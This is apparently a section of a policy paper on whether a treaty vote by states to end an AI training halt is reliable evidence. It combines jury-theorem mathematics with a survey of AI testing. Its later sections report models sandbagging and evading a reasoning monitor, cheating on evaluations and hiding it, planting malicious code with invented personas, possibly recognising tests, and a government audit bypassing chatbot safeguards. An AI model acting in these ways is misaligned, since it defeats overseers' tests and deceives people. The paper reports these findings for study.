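The circumstances that voters share include more than data. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, imagine a government that asks a panel of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. The economists never speak to each other, but they all see published accounts that make the banks look healthier than they are, and they all use theories that underestimate how closely the prices of certain credit derivatives move together. Hardly any of them predicts the recession. Even the weather can be a common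 cause of their judgments if it gives them all a headache. Similarly, governments could run separate tests of an AI system and still be wrong together if they all relied on the same mistaken theory of what the results meant.

Dietrich also considers perfectly rational voters whose only evidence is what they share. Tiredness and mood would not affect them, so nothing would make their votes vary. If fifteen such governments also began with the same prior, they would always vote alike, and their fifteen votes would contain no more information than one.

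### What remains of the jury theorem

Dietrich and Spiekermann replace Condorcet's assumptions with weaker ones. They assume that votes are independent once the whole problem is held fixed, including the true answer and every common cause of the votes. They also let competence vary, from above one half on easy problems to below one half on hard ones, where the evidence or something else misleads voters.

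Their condition on competence, called tendency to competence, requires competence to be at least as likely to lie any given amount above one half as the same amount below it. For example, a competence of 0.6 must be at least as likely as 0.4, and 0.9 at least as likely as 0.1. All voters must also be equally competent on any given problem.

Under these assumptions, a larger odd-numbered group is at least as likely to be right as a smaller one, but it can still be wrong. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches the probability that the problem is easy plus half the probability that competence is exactly one half.

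In the running example, if safe and unsafe are equally likely, the problem is easy 85 percent of the time and hard 15 percent. Moving from one state to fifteen raises the chance of a correct verdict from 60 to 79 percent on easy problems and lowers it from 40 to 21 percent on hard ones. The gain and the loss are the same size, but easy problems are far more common, so adding states raises the average chance of a correct verdict. It is 57 percent with one state, 70 percent with fifteen and 84 percent with 101, with a limit of 85 percent.

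A majority vote can be unreliable even when each voter is right more often than not. In one of Dietrich and Spiekermann's examples, each voter is right 99 percent of the time on the easy half of problems and 49 percent of the time on the hard half. A single voter is right on 74 percent of all problems, but a huge electorate is right on only 50 percent, because it nearly always gets the hard ones wrong. This is a greater worry for electorates than for treaties. Competence on the hard problems is so close to one half that accuracy falls slowly as voters are added, and a majority vote among 193 states would still be right about 70 percent of the time.

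Tendency to competence may not be a reasonable assumption for a vote to lift a halt. Its defenders argue that a voter who was usually wrong would eventually notice and start voting the other way. That may be true of weather forecasters, who learn the next day whether they were right, but states that kept voting to continue a halt would not find out.

It's also unclear which group of problems a vote to lift the halt belongs in, and the theorem can't settle this. Governments may do well on questions about the safety of technology in general and badly on questions about systems more powerful than any that exist. If hard problems outnumbered easy ones in that narrower group, and each state had a 0.4 chance of being right on a hard problem and a 0.6 chance on an easy one, adding states would make the majority less reliable.

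If the assumption does hold, the parties still have a reason to count votes, and even to require more than a simple majority. Suppose they require only 80 percent confidence. With a competence of 0.6 and the evidence in the running example, they should require twelve votes out of fifteen. Ten would be enough under Condorcet's assumptions, so shared evidence can either raise the threshold the parties need or leave no threshold high enough. If the states were better at reading the evidence, with a competence of 0.7, ten votes would again be enough for 80 percent confidence, but there would still be no threshold that gave 85 percent.

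## What if states share only some of their evidence, or follow a leading state?

Most real cases lie between fifteen states that judge independently and fifteen that read the same file. France might run some safety tests of its own and rely on American results for the rest. Its errors would then partly overlap with those of other states that use those results. A correlation coefficient is the usual measure of this overlap, and several jury theorems use it.

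### How many votes are fifteen correlated votes worth?

If two states each have competence p, and their votes have correlation ρ given the true answer, both are right with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). At a competence of 0.6, two independent states (ρ = 0) are both wrong 16 percent of the time. This rises to 23 percent if ρ is 0.3, and if ρ is 1, the two states always vote alike.

When states make the same errors, those errors cancel out less. If ρ is the correlation between any two states' votes being correct, the variance of the share of correct votes among n states is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if they were independent. The n states therefore have the same variance as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent states, which is called the effective number of votes. At ρ = 0.3, 15 states count as about 2.9 independent states and 150 count as about 3.3. The effective number stays below 1/0.3, or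 about 3.3, however many states vote.

This number measures how much the vote share varies, not how much one can learn from a vote, so it can overstate the strength of the evidence. In the earlier example of fully shared evidence, no vote could raise the posterior above 82 percent. Yet the correlation between states' votes in that example is only 0.01 to 0.03, because their separate misreadings hide most of what they have in common. The formula would therefore count the fifteen states as at least eleven independent ones, and eleven independent yes votes would give a posterior of 99 percent.

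The effective number can also understate how much evidence the votes provide. Suppose six states always copy the United States and the other eight judge independently. The average correlation over all pairs is 0.2, so the effective number is 3.9. But someone who knew which states were copying could count the seven-state bloc as one vote and still have nine independent votes. If the vote were twelve to three and the bloc voted yes, they would count six yes votes and three no votes. The posterior would be 77 percent, compared with 97 percent if all fifteen votes were treated as independent.

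### When a larger group does worse

Krishna Ladha proved in 1992 that a majority can still be more reliable than its average member if the average correlation between votes is below a certain bound, which gets tighter as the group grows. In 1993 he treated votes as independent once a common factor, such as shared information, is held fixed, and found that majorities still beat individuals under broad conditions, but by less as the correlation rises. Berg (1993), in *Condorcet's jury theorem, dependency among jurors*, let each voter's chance of being right depend on all the earlier votes, as it might in a roll call. An early mistake can then persist, and if the correlation is strong, even a huge group does not approach certainty of being right.

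Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, reviews this work and shows that adding voters can make a majority less reliable. One of his theorems assumes that votes are correlated only in pairs, with no further correlations among three or more. Under this assumption, if each state is right 60 percent of the time and the correlation between any two votes is 0.1, a majority vote among seven states is right 65 percent of the time, but among fifteen only 62 percent. At this level of competence, adding states helps again once there are more than 75, but the model allows only correlations below about 0.03 in groups that large.

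Negative correlation helps a simple majority, because one state tends to be right when another is wrong. Ladha found that it can help even when some voters are poorly informed. Rival blocs with opposite biases might produce negative correlation, but the lowest correlation that fifteen states can all have with each other is −1/14, or about −0.07. At that limit, exactly nine of the fifteen would be right every time. A simple majority would then always decide correctly, but the halt would never end under a threshold of twelve because at most nine states would vote to end it.

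Knowing the correlation exactly is not enough to work out how reliable the majority is. Kaniovski's example is a jury of three, each with a competence of 0.75 and a correlation of 0.2 between each pair. The majority could be right anywhere from 70 to 90 percent of the time, depending on how often all three err together. If the jurors were independent, it would be right 84 percent of the time. Under a unanimity rule the ranking reverses, and the jury with the most reliable majority gives the least reliable unanimous verdicts. In the 70 percent case the three are never all wrong, so a unanimous verdict is certain to be correct. In the 90 percent case they are all wrong a tenth of the time, and a unanimous verdict is correct only 82 percent of the time (with even prior odds).

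### What correlation does to a threshold of twelve

To calculate a threshold, then, one has to choose a whole pattern of dependence. A common choice is to let the states' chance of being right vary from question to question around an average of 0.6, following a beta distribution. It fits Ladha's idea of a common factor, and Berg's model leads to the same distribution of votes. With fifteen states and even prior odds, it gives these results:

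| Correlation | Posterior after 12 to 3 | Posterior after 15 to 0 | Yes votes needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 99.8% | 12 |
| 0.02 | 94% | 99% | 13 |
| 0.05 | 89% | 98% | 14 |
| 0.1 | 82% | 94% | no number is enough |
| 0.3 | 64% | 81% | no number is enough |

Positive correlation makes lopsided votes more common, whichever side is right. Kaniovski notes that this makes supermajorities for the correct answer more likely. Suppose fifteen states need twelve votes to lift the halt. If resuming is safe, a correlation of 0.1 lowers the chance that they continue the halt from 91 percent to 78 percent. But if resuming is unsafe, it raises the chance that they lift the halt from 0.2 percent to 3.7 percent.

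Correlation also makes the percentage of yes votes matter in itself, which it did not when votes were independent. In a very large group under the beta pattern, the posterior depends on this percentage and hardly at all on the margin. At a correlation of 0.05, a yes vote of about 68 percent would justify 95 percent confidence, and at 0.1 it would take about 84 percent. A two-thirds rule would be right for a large group if the correlation were about 0.045. This is a better defence of two-thirds than Condorcet's own theorem offers, but it holds only if the correlation is very close to that value.

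### Following a leading state

In 1989, Philip Boland, Frank Proschan and Y. L. Tong modelled one source of correlation between votes. In their model, each voter copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise votes on its own judgment. The leader and the voters are equally competent.

When the leader is wrong, a state is right only if it judges independently and correctly, which has probability (1 − π)p. In a large group, the majority is likely to be right despite the leader's mistake only if this probability is above one half, so π must be below 1 − 1/(2p). At a competence of 0.6, the limit is about 0.17. If states copy more often than that, the majority in a very large group is right only when the leader is, which is 60 percent of the time. With fifteen states that copy half the time, the majority is right 62 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent if they all judge independently.

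*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) shows that the correlation between two votes in this model is π². The limit of 0.17 on copying is therefore a limit of 0.028 on correlation. A statistician might well call a correlation of 0.03 between two governments' judgments negligible, but it would be enough to stop a large group from approaching certainty.

Suppose the fifteen voting states are allies of a leading state that has announced it thinks resuming is safe. If each ally copies the leader half the time, it votes yes with probability 0.8 if resuming is safe and 0.7 if it is not. Its yes multiplies the odds of safety by 1.14, compared with 1.5 for an independent yes. Its no divides the odds by 1.5, the same as an independent no, because an ally that breaks with the leader must have used its own judgment. After a vote of twelve to three among these allies, the posterior probability that resuming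 is safe is 69 percent. A unanimous yes vote raises it to only 92 percent.

The analogy's weak point is its assumption that the leader knows no more than its followers. A state with large AI laboratories and a big intelligence service probably knows more, and allies may copy it for that reason. If the leader is right 90 percent of the time, fifteen allies that copy it half the time reach a correct majority 90 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent on their own. Copying helps fifteen states whenever the leader is right more than about 78 percent of the time. Copying the same leader would make 101 states less accurate, because they would be right 98 percent of the time on their own.

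Copying a leader can therefore be sensible and still weaken the vote as evidence. With the better leader, a vote of twelve to three gives a posterior of 93 percent, but the leader's opinion alone would have given 90. *Are good leaders truly good?* (2023) describes the paradox that a jury theorem can fail precisely because the leader is reliable. A state that is right 60 percent of the time should, if it only wants the right answer, defer to one that is right 90 percent of the time. If all fifteen do so, the vote will be unanimous whichever way it goes, and no one can be more than 90 percent confident that the result is right.

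Deference does not always destroy independence, though. Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, argues that the presence of opinion leaders does not by itself establish whether votes are independent. Fifteen states that each deferred to a different, better-informed adviser would be more competent and could still be independent. The threat to independence arises when many states defer to the same adviser.

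Real allies would also differ from Boland's voters, who each decide by chance whether to copy. The same governments would probably copy every time, like the bloc of seven described earlier. Consistent copying is easier to correct for if the blocs are known, but it may not be obvious from outside whether a government has adopted an ally's verdict or looked at the ally's evidence and reached the same verdict.

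### Who listens to whom

States may also influence each other without all following one leader. Braha and de Aguiar (2025), in *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks*, study voters who repeatedly copy someone chosen at random, either another voter or one of a few committed voters who never change their minds. With three committed voters on the right side and two on the wrong side, each of the others ends up right 60 percent of the time. Their formula implies that the majority is right only about 69 percent of the time, however many others there are. With thirty committed voters on the right side and twenty on the wrong side, it would be right about 92 percent of the time. The majority's accuracy therefore depends much more on the number of committed voters than on the number of followers.

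Their follow-up, *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), compares simulated patterns of contact between voters. When a few voters have very many connections, they become secondary opinion leaders, and votes are more strongly correlated and majorities less accurate. When voters mostly copy their neighbours, as on a ring, errors stay local and majorities are more accurate. In all the simulated networks, a majority was more accurate than a single voter but less accurate than if voters had listened only to the committed ones.

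*Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato 2017) shows that, with a suitable voting rule, the probability of a correct decision still approaches one as the group grows if the average covariance between voters shrinks towards zero. A treaty might come closer to meeting this condition by admitting states that consult different neighbours. The average would stay high if new members all consulted Washington.

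The voters in these models are very unlike governments. In both of Braha and de Aguiar's papers, voters copy opinions without weighing reasons, and in the second they start with no reliable information of their own. Governments that consult each other could spread a good argument as well as a bad verdict. I expect the point about hubs to apply to governments too, since it depends only on many voters having the same source, but the percentages are not forecasts.

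### What the parties would have to assume

Under the beta pattern, the threshold a treaty needs depends on small differences in correlation. A threshold of twelve is high enough only if the correlation is below about 0.02, and fourteen only if it is below about 0.06. Above about 0.09, even requiring unanimity is not enough.

There would be no data to estimate the correlation from before the first vote, and that vote would add little. Later votes would help only if the right answers became known. Votes on other subjects might show which governments tend to vote together, but not whether they tend to be wrong together about AI.

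One coefficient cannot fully describe the dependence between votes. Kaniovski counts 32,752 correlations among the pairs, triples and larger groups of fifteen voters. The parties could replace most of these with an assumption about where states get their information, for example that seven states rely on one ally and the rest on themselves. They could at least check that assumption against what governments read and whom they consult.

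## How many independent sources of evidence about frontier AI do states have?

In the running example, the shared evidence points to "safe" in 90 percent of safe cases and 20 percent of unsafe ones, so no vote can raise the posterior above 82 percent. If the states had two sources this good, with unrelated errors, and both pointed to "safe", the limit would be 95.3 percent, just above the 95 percent that the states require. A second source could therefore determine whether any voting threshold can meet that requirement.

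The second source would have to be almost completely separate from the first, though. When resuming is unsafe and the first source wrongly indicates that it is safe, an independent second source makes the same error 20 percent of the time. If that figure were 25 percent, and nothing changed in the cases where resuming is safe, the limit would fall to 94 percent.

### Who tests the models

Most of what governments know about the newest models comes from the companies that made them. When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on what the model can do and how it might cause harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers both the company's own tests and outside tests. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, examined how easily someone could monitor the model's reasoning. SecureBio, a non-profit, tested its abilities in biology,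 and Irregular, a security company, tested its abilities in hacking. OpenAI's card for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, lists hacking tests by Irregular, AISI and AISI's American counterpart.

All these outsiders tested a model that OpenAI supplied, and they had little time. AISI did not finish testing how well people could monitor Astra when it works as an agent. For GPT-5.5, AISI could not check the final version of the safeguards, so the public had only OpenAI's word that they worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Anthropic's models have had similarly short tests. AISI had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6, according to figures miclchen collected in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

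The best-known private evaluator is METR, an American non-profit that measures how well AI systems do long tasks. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report before publication. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and changed no conclusions because of it. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR had accepted the same approval terms for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

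### Who can withhold a model

Developers can also refuse access altogether. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without letting AISI test it first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests, and that similar American organisations did get access.

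Governments can also interfere with testing. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get new models from either company. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share models with AISI before release. By 11 October it had reversed that decision, according to a Telegraph story carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The short interruption showed that the US government could deprive Britain, and any ally that relies on British tests, of their best evidence.

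The American testing centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, has no permanent head, and has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). For now, other governments therefore have no new reports from it. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics worry that the centre might now soften its findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money and influence.

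China has evaluators, including the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which also builds models. No public evidence indicates that American companies give these evaluators unreleased models. Chinese and American evaluators may therefore share fewer mistakes than British and American evaluators do, but each side knows much less about the other's best systems.

### Evidence that needs no permission

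Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it for as long as they like. The AI Security Institute tested two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that their hacking abilities were similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A government with a good laboratory could therefore study systems that are less than a year behind the frontier, at least in hacking, without asking any company.

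Governments can also test products that are already on sale. In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government for Congress, secretly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. Its investigators got past the safeguards of all four in less than twelve hours of testing and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The auditors agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance. Still, the agency checked the developers' safeguards using its own methods and only ordinary access.

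Neither approach works for the newest models before release, or for the versions without safeguards that developers lend to trusted testers. These models matter most for judging what a larger training run would produce.

### Reports that collect other people's tests

The International AI Safety Report, whose second edition appeared in February 2026, has the broadest political backing of any document on the subject. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and more than 30 countries nominated experts to advise on it. In 2025 the United Nations set up a 40-member scientific panel to write similar assessments. Both the report and the panel review existing research, so they depend on developers and a few evaluators for evidence about the newest models.

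Such reviews can help states read the evidence more competently. A finance ministry that misunderstands a system card may understand the international report. But the reviews do not make the evidence itself less likely to mislead.

An international network of state institutes has also run joint tests. In its first exercise, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of one model, Meta's Llama 3.1. When several institutes test the same model, they can see whether a result depends on how one of them ran the test, but if they all use the same questions, a flaw in those questions will affect all their results.

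| Source | Where the models come from | What could cut it off or distort it |
|---|---|---|
| System cards | The developer | The developer's own interests |
| METR | Developers | Refusal of access, or a veto on publication |
| AISI | Developers and public downloads | Refusal of access, or pressure from Washington |
| American testing centre | Developers and public downloads | White House influence, or silence |
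| Chinese evaluators | Mostly Chinese developers and public downloads | Lack of access to American models |
| Tests of products on sale | The public version | Safeguards that hide what the model can do |
| International report and UN panel | They test none themselves | Errors in any of the above |

On a generous count, there might be three or four partly separate sources of evidence about the newest American models, none of which could produce that evidence without the developer. A state with no testing institute of its own has to rely on whatever these sources publish.

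### One fault, many readers

Two sources that seem independent can repeat the same error. OpenAI reports that Astra answered 55.8 percent of 322 virology questions correctly, and SecureBio, the outside evaluator, reports 57.8 percent on its Virology Capabilities Test. Both figures come from the same 322 questions, which SecureBio supplied. The close match suggests that OpenAI ran the test properly, but it does not show that the questions are a good measure of danger.

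Public benchmarks can spread errors further. SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming problems that developers used for years to compare their models. OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that models often failed, and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4 percent of those had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, which made models look worse than they were. Leading models had also seen some of the benchmark's problems during training, which made them look better than they were. Any government that used this benchmark to follow AI progress was exposed to both errors.

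OpenAI found another fault in SEC-bench Pro, which tests whether models can find security flaws in software. The public grading program did not reliably determine whether a model had found the right flaw. OpenAI had used that program for GPT-5.6 Sol's system card before replacing it with a better method. Anyone else who used the public program would have had the same problem.

Rival developers may also share a contractor. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, Irregular tested Astra for OpenAI, and Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular for three incidents in which Anthropic's models reached other organisations' systems during tests.

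New questions and new contractors would not help if the model made the tests misleading. Researchers worry about sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. OpenAI told Astra to do this on questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that could read Astra's written reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of cases, compared with nearly all cases for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

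Astra sandbagged because it was instructed to, which is not evidence that it sandbags otherwise. But if a future model sandbagged without being instructed to, fifteen governments could each build a laboratory, write their own tests and all get the same falsely reassuring answer, because institutional independence would not remove the common cause of their errors, which is the model's own behavior.

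### Three readings of one set of results

Evaluators with the same data may disagree about what it means. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended on how METR treated cheating. The model had exploited bugs in the tests, in one case extracting hidden source code that revealed the answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

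If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours. If METR discards the attempts that involved cheating, it is 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. If cheating counts as success, it is more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

There is a case for each way of counting. A model that cheats has not done the task, but finding a way to cheat may be the kind of ability that should worry a government. France could honestly read these results as fairly reassuring while Japan read them as alarming, so states with the same evidence may still vote differently.

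METR concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. Its own data left the most room for judgement here, so it relied partly on the long-term trend in AI abilities and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had given it.

METR also found GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour reassuring in one respect. The model cheated and hid misconduct fairly openly, and OpenAI detected and reported it, which suggests that OpenAI would also detect something worse. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. A cleaner record could therefore lead one state to vote to end the halt and another to vote to keep it.

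### Do evaluators ever disagree with developers?

Outside evaluators can find serious misbehaviour and publish it, as AISI did with Claude Mythos 5. AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and 17 of those actions were by Mythos 5. In one case the model tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off some safeguards, so the runs did not resemble normal use.

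Anthropic later reported severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80 percent with Mythos 5, according to Ticong. AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they can tell when they are being tested. This matters for a vote to lift the halt because only improved training would give much reason to think the models would behave well in real use.

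AISI also gave OpenAI unwelcome results about Astra. In long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80 percent of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing, which could undermine monitoring. AISI also took its own measurements and confirmed OpenAI's finding that Astra could control its written reasoning much better than GPT-5.6 Sol could.

Some of the published evidence does more than repeat the developers' view. AISI's findings are useful because it runs its own tests and interprets the results itself. But it did not get Mythos 5.1 before release, so it could not check whether the improvement was real while Anthropic could still change the safeguards.

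Agreement between evaluators and developers is harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that METR's testing was consistent with Anthropic's view that Mythos 5 remained well below the company's human engineers at AI research. This is useful confirmation if METR had its own data. But if METR relied on data from Anthropic, as it partly relied on OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 Sol, some of the agreement only reflects shared evidence.

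### If ministries use the same AI to read the evidence

The Astra system card is very long, and few officials will read all of it. Many will probably ask a language model for a summary. If fifteen ministries use the same few models, they may rely on the same errors as well as the same evidence.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. Switching to another company's best model might therefore help a ministry less than it hopes.

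*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that models used as judges favour models similar to themselves. This could be a problem if officials use one company's model to assess the safety of its successor. OpenAI already does something similar when it uses GPT-5.6 Sol to look for signs of misbehaviour in Astra's reasoning, although it also checks some of the results by hand.

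These studies did not cover governments or safety reports, and they predate the models that ministries would use now, so we can't apply the 60 percent figure to a vote. But shared reading tools would further weaken the case for applying the jury theorem, because a majority cannot correct misreadings that the states share.

### Agreement about Iraq's weapons

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American and British governments both believed that Iraq had biological weapons. They were wrong, and official inquiries found that they had relied partly on the same source.

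An Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile factories. The Germans passed his claims to American military intelligence, which circulated about a hundred reports based on them. In 2005, the American commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction found that virtually all American information about the mobile factories came from him, and that he had made it up. The CIA was not able to question him itself until March 2004, a year after the invasion.

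A few other sources seemed to confirm the story, but American military intelligence had declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002. His claims still appeared in the national intelligence estimate that October. Britain's Butler Review concluded in 2004 that an allied intelligence service's reports on biological agents were seriously flawed. An outsider who knew that London and Washington agreed, but not where their reports came from, would have given their agreement far too much weight.

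The fabricator was only one cause of the failure. The American government's case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme rested largely on aluminium tubes that officials thought were for enriching uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy correctly thought the tubes were for something else, probably rockets. Because Iraq had hidden weapons before, many analysts also assumed it was still hiding them, and they took a lack of evidence as a sign of successful concealment. Different sources would not necessarily have corrected that assumption.

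Better access produced better evidence. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, looked for the mobile factories and reported the following March that they had found no sign of them. Their findings came from visiting the sites rather than from the defector. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be evaluators who could examine a developer's models and records without relying on the developer to choose what they see.

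Intelligence services could also share secret information about AI, but very little is publicly known about how much they share. They may be good at finding hidden data centres. But a source inside a laboratory who says that its researchers have solved alignment could easily mislead governments, as Curveball did with his false claims about Iraqi biological weapons, particularly if several allies received the claim without learning that it came from one person.

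### What a halt would change

A halt would reduce the amount of new evidence available to states. Developers publish system cards when they release new models, and they would have fewer models to release if they could not train larger ones. Outside evaluators would also have fewer new systems to test. States would have to use what they knew about smaller or older models to judge whether larger training runs were safe.

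Under MIRI's draft, the technical body that proposes compute limits could also test new models trained within those limits. It would choose the methods and run the tests at its own sites or at monitored ones. Member states might learn which tests it ran and receive a summary of the results, but they would not get access to another party's models unless the owner agreed. According to MIRI's summary, the details would be secret by default. The head of the body could release those details if doing so might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

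There are good reasons to keep detailed results secret, since they could show which methods make a model more dangerous or expose a company's trade secrets. But a state that received only the summary could not check whether the tests were sound, whereas outsiders can now at least try to check a public benchmark. If fifteen states voted based on one summary, their votes would mostly reflect how much they trusted the body that wrote it.

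The United States and China would be better informed than the others. Each would use its own intelligence services to verify compliance, and training runs large enough to need monitoring would require approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. That would give them two partly separate views of whether anyone was cheating. These views would help less in deciding whether it was safe to resume, and the tests in Scher and colleagues' draft are also meant for a different decision, whether the agreement's limits need to change.

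A halt would, however, give evaluators more time. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building its hardest simulated cyberattack, and that GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in just over five hours the first time AISI used the test. AISI calls its results a floor for what the models can do. With no stronger models arriving, testers could study the existing ones for years instead of days, repeat one another's work and find flaws in their methods. This would give the voting states more independent evidence only if several groups of testers had access to the models, and the draft leaves access up to the models' owners.

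## What does a vote show when some states vote for their national interest?

Even if every government had excellent evidence, a vote to lift the halt might reveal little about safety, because governments have other reasons to vote yes or no. A government whose companies lead the field might want to resume to benefit them, while one whose companies lag might want to wait. A partisan state votes the same way regardless of the evidence. An evidence-following state votes according to what it believes about safety, and the calculations so far have assumed that all fifteen states do this.

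### What governments would want

No government has voted on ending an AI halt, so any claim about how one would vote is an inference from its situation and its current statements about AI.

The United States has a reason to resume AI development, since Finke puts its models about seven months ahead of China's. Donald Trump told CBS in November, "If we don't have it, China's going to have it," according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. His science adviser told the UN Security Council that concerns about AI are "not a reason to pause its further development", as The Free Press Journal's *AI Leaders Urge UN For Global Safeguards* (2026) reports.

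An administration with these views would be unlikely to sign a halt at all. A later one might, since some American politicians already want to pause advanced AI development. It would presumably still want to keep the American lead, but that could be a reason to vote either way. Ending the halt would let American companies use their better chips. Continuing it would stop China from catching up by training larger models, though Chinese researchers might close the gap with better methods if the halt didn't restrict research.

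Chinese commentators already suspect Americans of wanting to preserve the US lead in AI. In a September essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a global slowdown but also wanted the United States to keep restricting chip sales to China. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

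China could want a longer halt or a shorter one. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, thinks China is "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, AsiaOne reports. If he is right, a long halt would give Chinese chipmakers time to catch up, and China might vote against ending it until they had. But if China thought the halt was keeping it in second place, it might want to resume development at once. Its public statements fit either vote. Its UN ambassador has called for stronger regulation and emergency response, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), but in the same debate he criticised unnamed powers for seeking "digital hegemony".

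Emmanuel Macron told the UN General Assembly that France, an EU member, intends to compete at the frontier of AI and that countries should be able to audit AI models themselves, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). France might therefore vote on the evidence, or it might vote to end the halt as soon as its own developers were ready.

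States that sell chips, chipmaking machines or data-centre space would probably lose business during a halt, so they have a commercial reason to end it. This is an inference from trade, not from any stated position on a halt. The loss might be modest, because companies would still need chips to run existing models. The United States could also influence some of these states. It announced a rule on 16 November that requires licences to ship advanced American chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Governments that need such licences may hesitate to vote against the United States.

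Countries without large AI developers would share the danger but have had little say over it. The foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo told the Security Council that developing countries must not be mere users of technologies designed elsewhere (The Straits Times, *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*, 2026). Pakistan backed calls to pace frontier AI but warned that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026). Such states could vote either way, depending on whether they fear the technology more than being shut out of it.

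*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the American and Chinese governments announced their AI dialogue in September. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes their understanding that humans should be involved in military AI decisions. None of this limits AI training, so it is a poor guide to how either country would vote on ending such a limit.

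Interested parties could also try to influence the result. Finke expects organisations with money at stake to work hard to satisfy whatever condition would end the halt, regardless of its purpose. Others might spend resources on keeping the halt in place after it was no longer needed. If the condition is a vote, either side could lobby governments or buy votes, as has happened in other international bodies.

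They could also pay for reassuring or alarming research. In the running example, the shared evidence wrongly points to "safe" in 20 percent of unsafe cases. If developers' efforts raised that figure to 30 percent, the highest posterior any vote could produce would fall from 82 percent to 75 percent, even if every state followed the evidence.

### What ten votes out of fifteen can mean

Suppose ten of the fifteen states must vote yes to lift the halt, and six are partisans for resuming. The motion then needs only four yes votes from the nine states that follow the evidence. If those nine vote five to four against resuming, the posterior probability that resuming is safe falls to 0.40, from 0.50 before the vote. The motion passes even though the votes are, on balance, evidence that resuming is unsafe.

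Suppose instead that four states are partisans for continuing the halt and the other eleven follow the evidence. Ten of those eleven must then vote yes to end the halt, and if exactly ten do, the posterior is about 0.97.

| Partisan states | Evidence-following votes in a 10–5 result | Posterior | Chance of lifting the halt if resuming is safe | Chance if it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 yes, 5 no | 88% | 40% | 3% |
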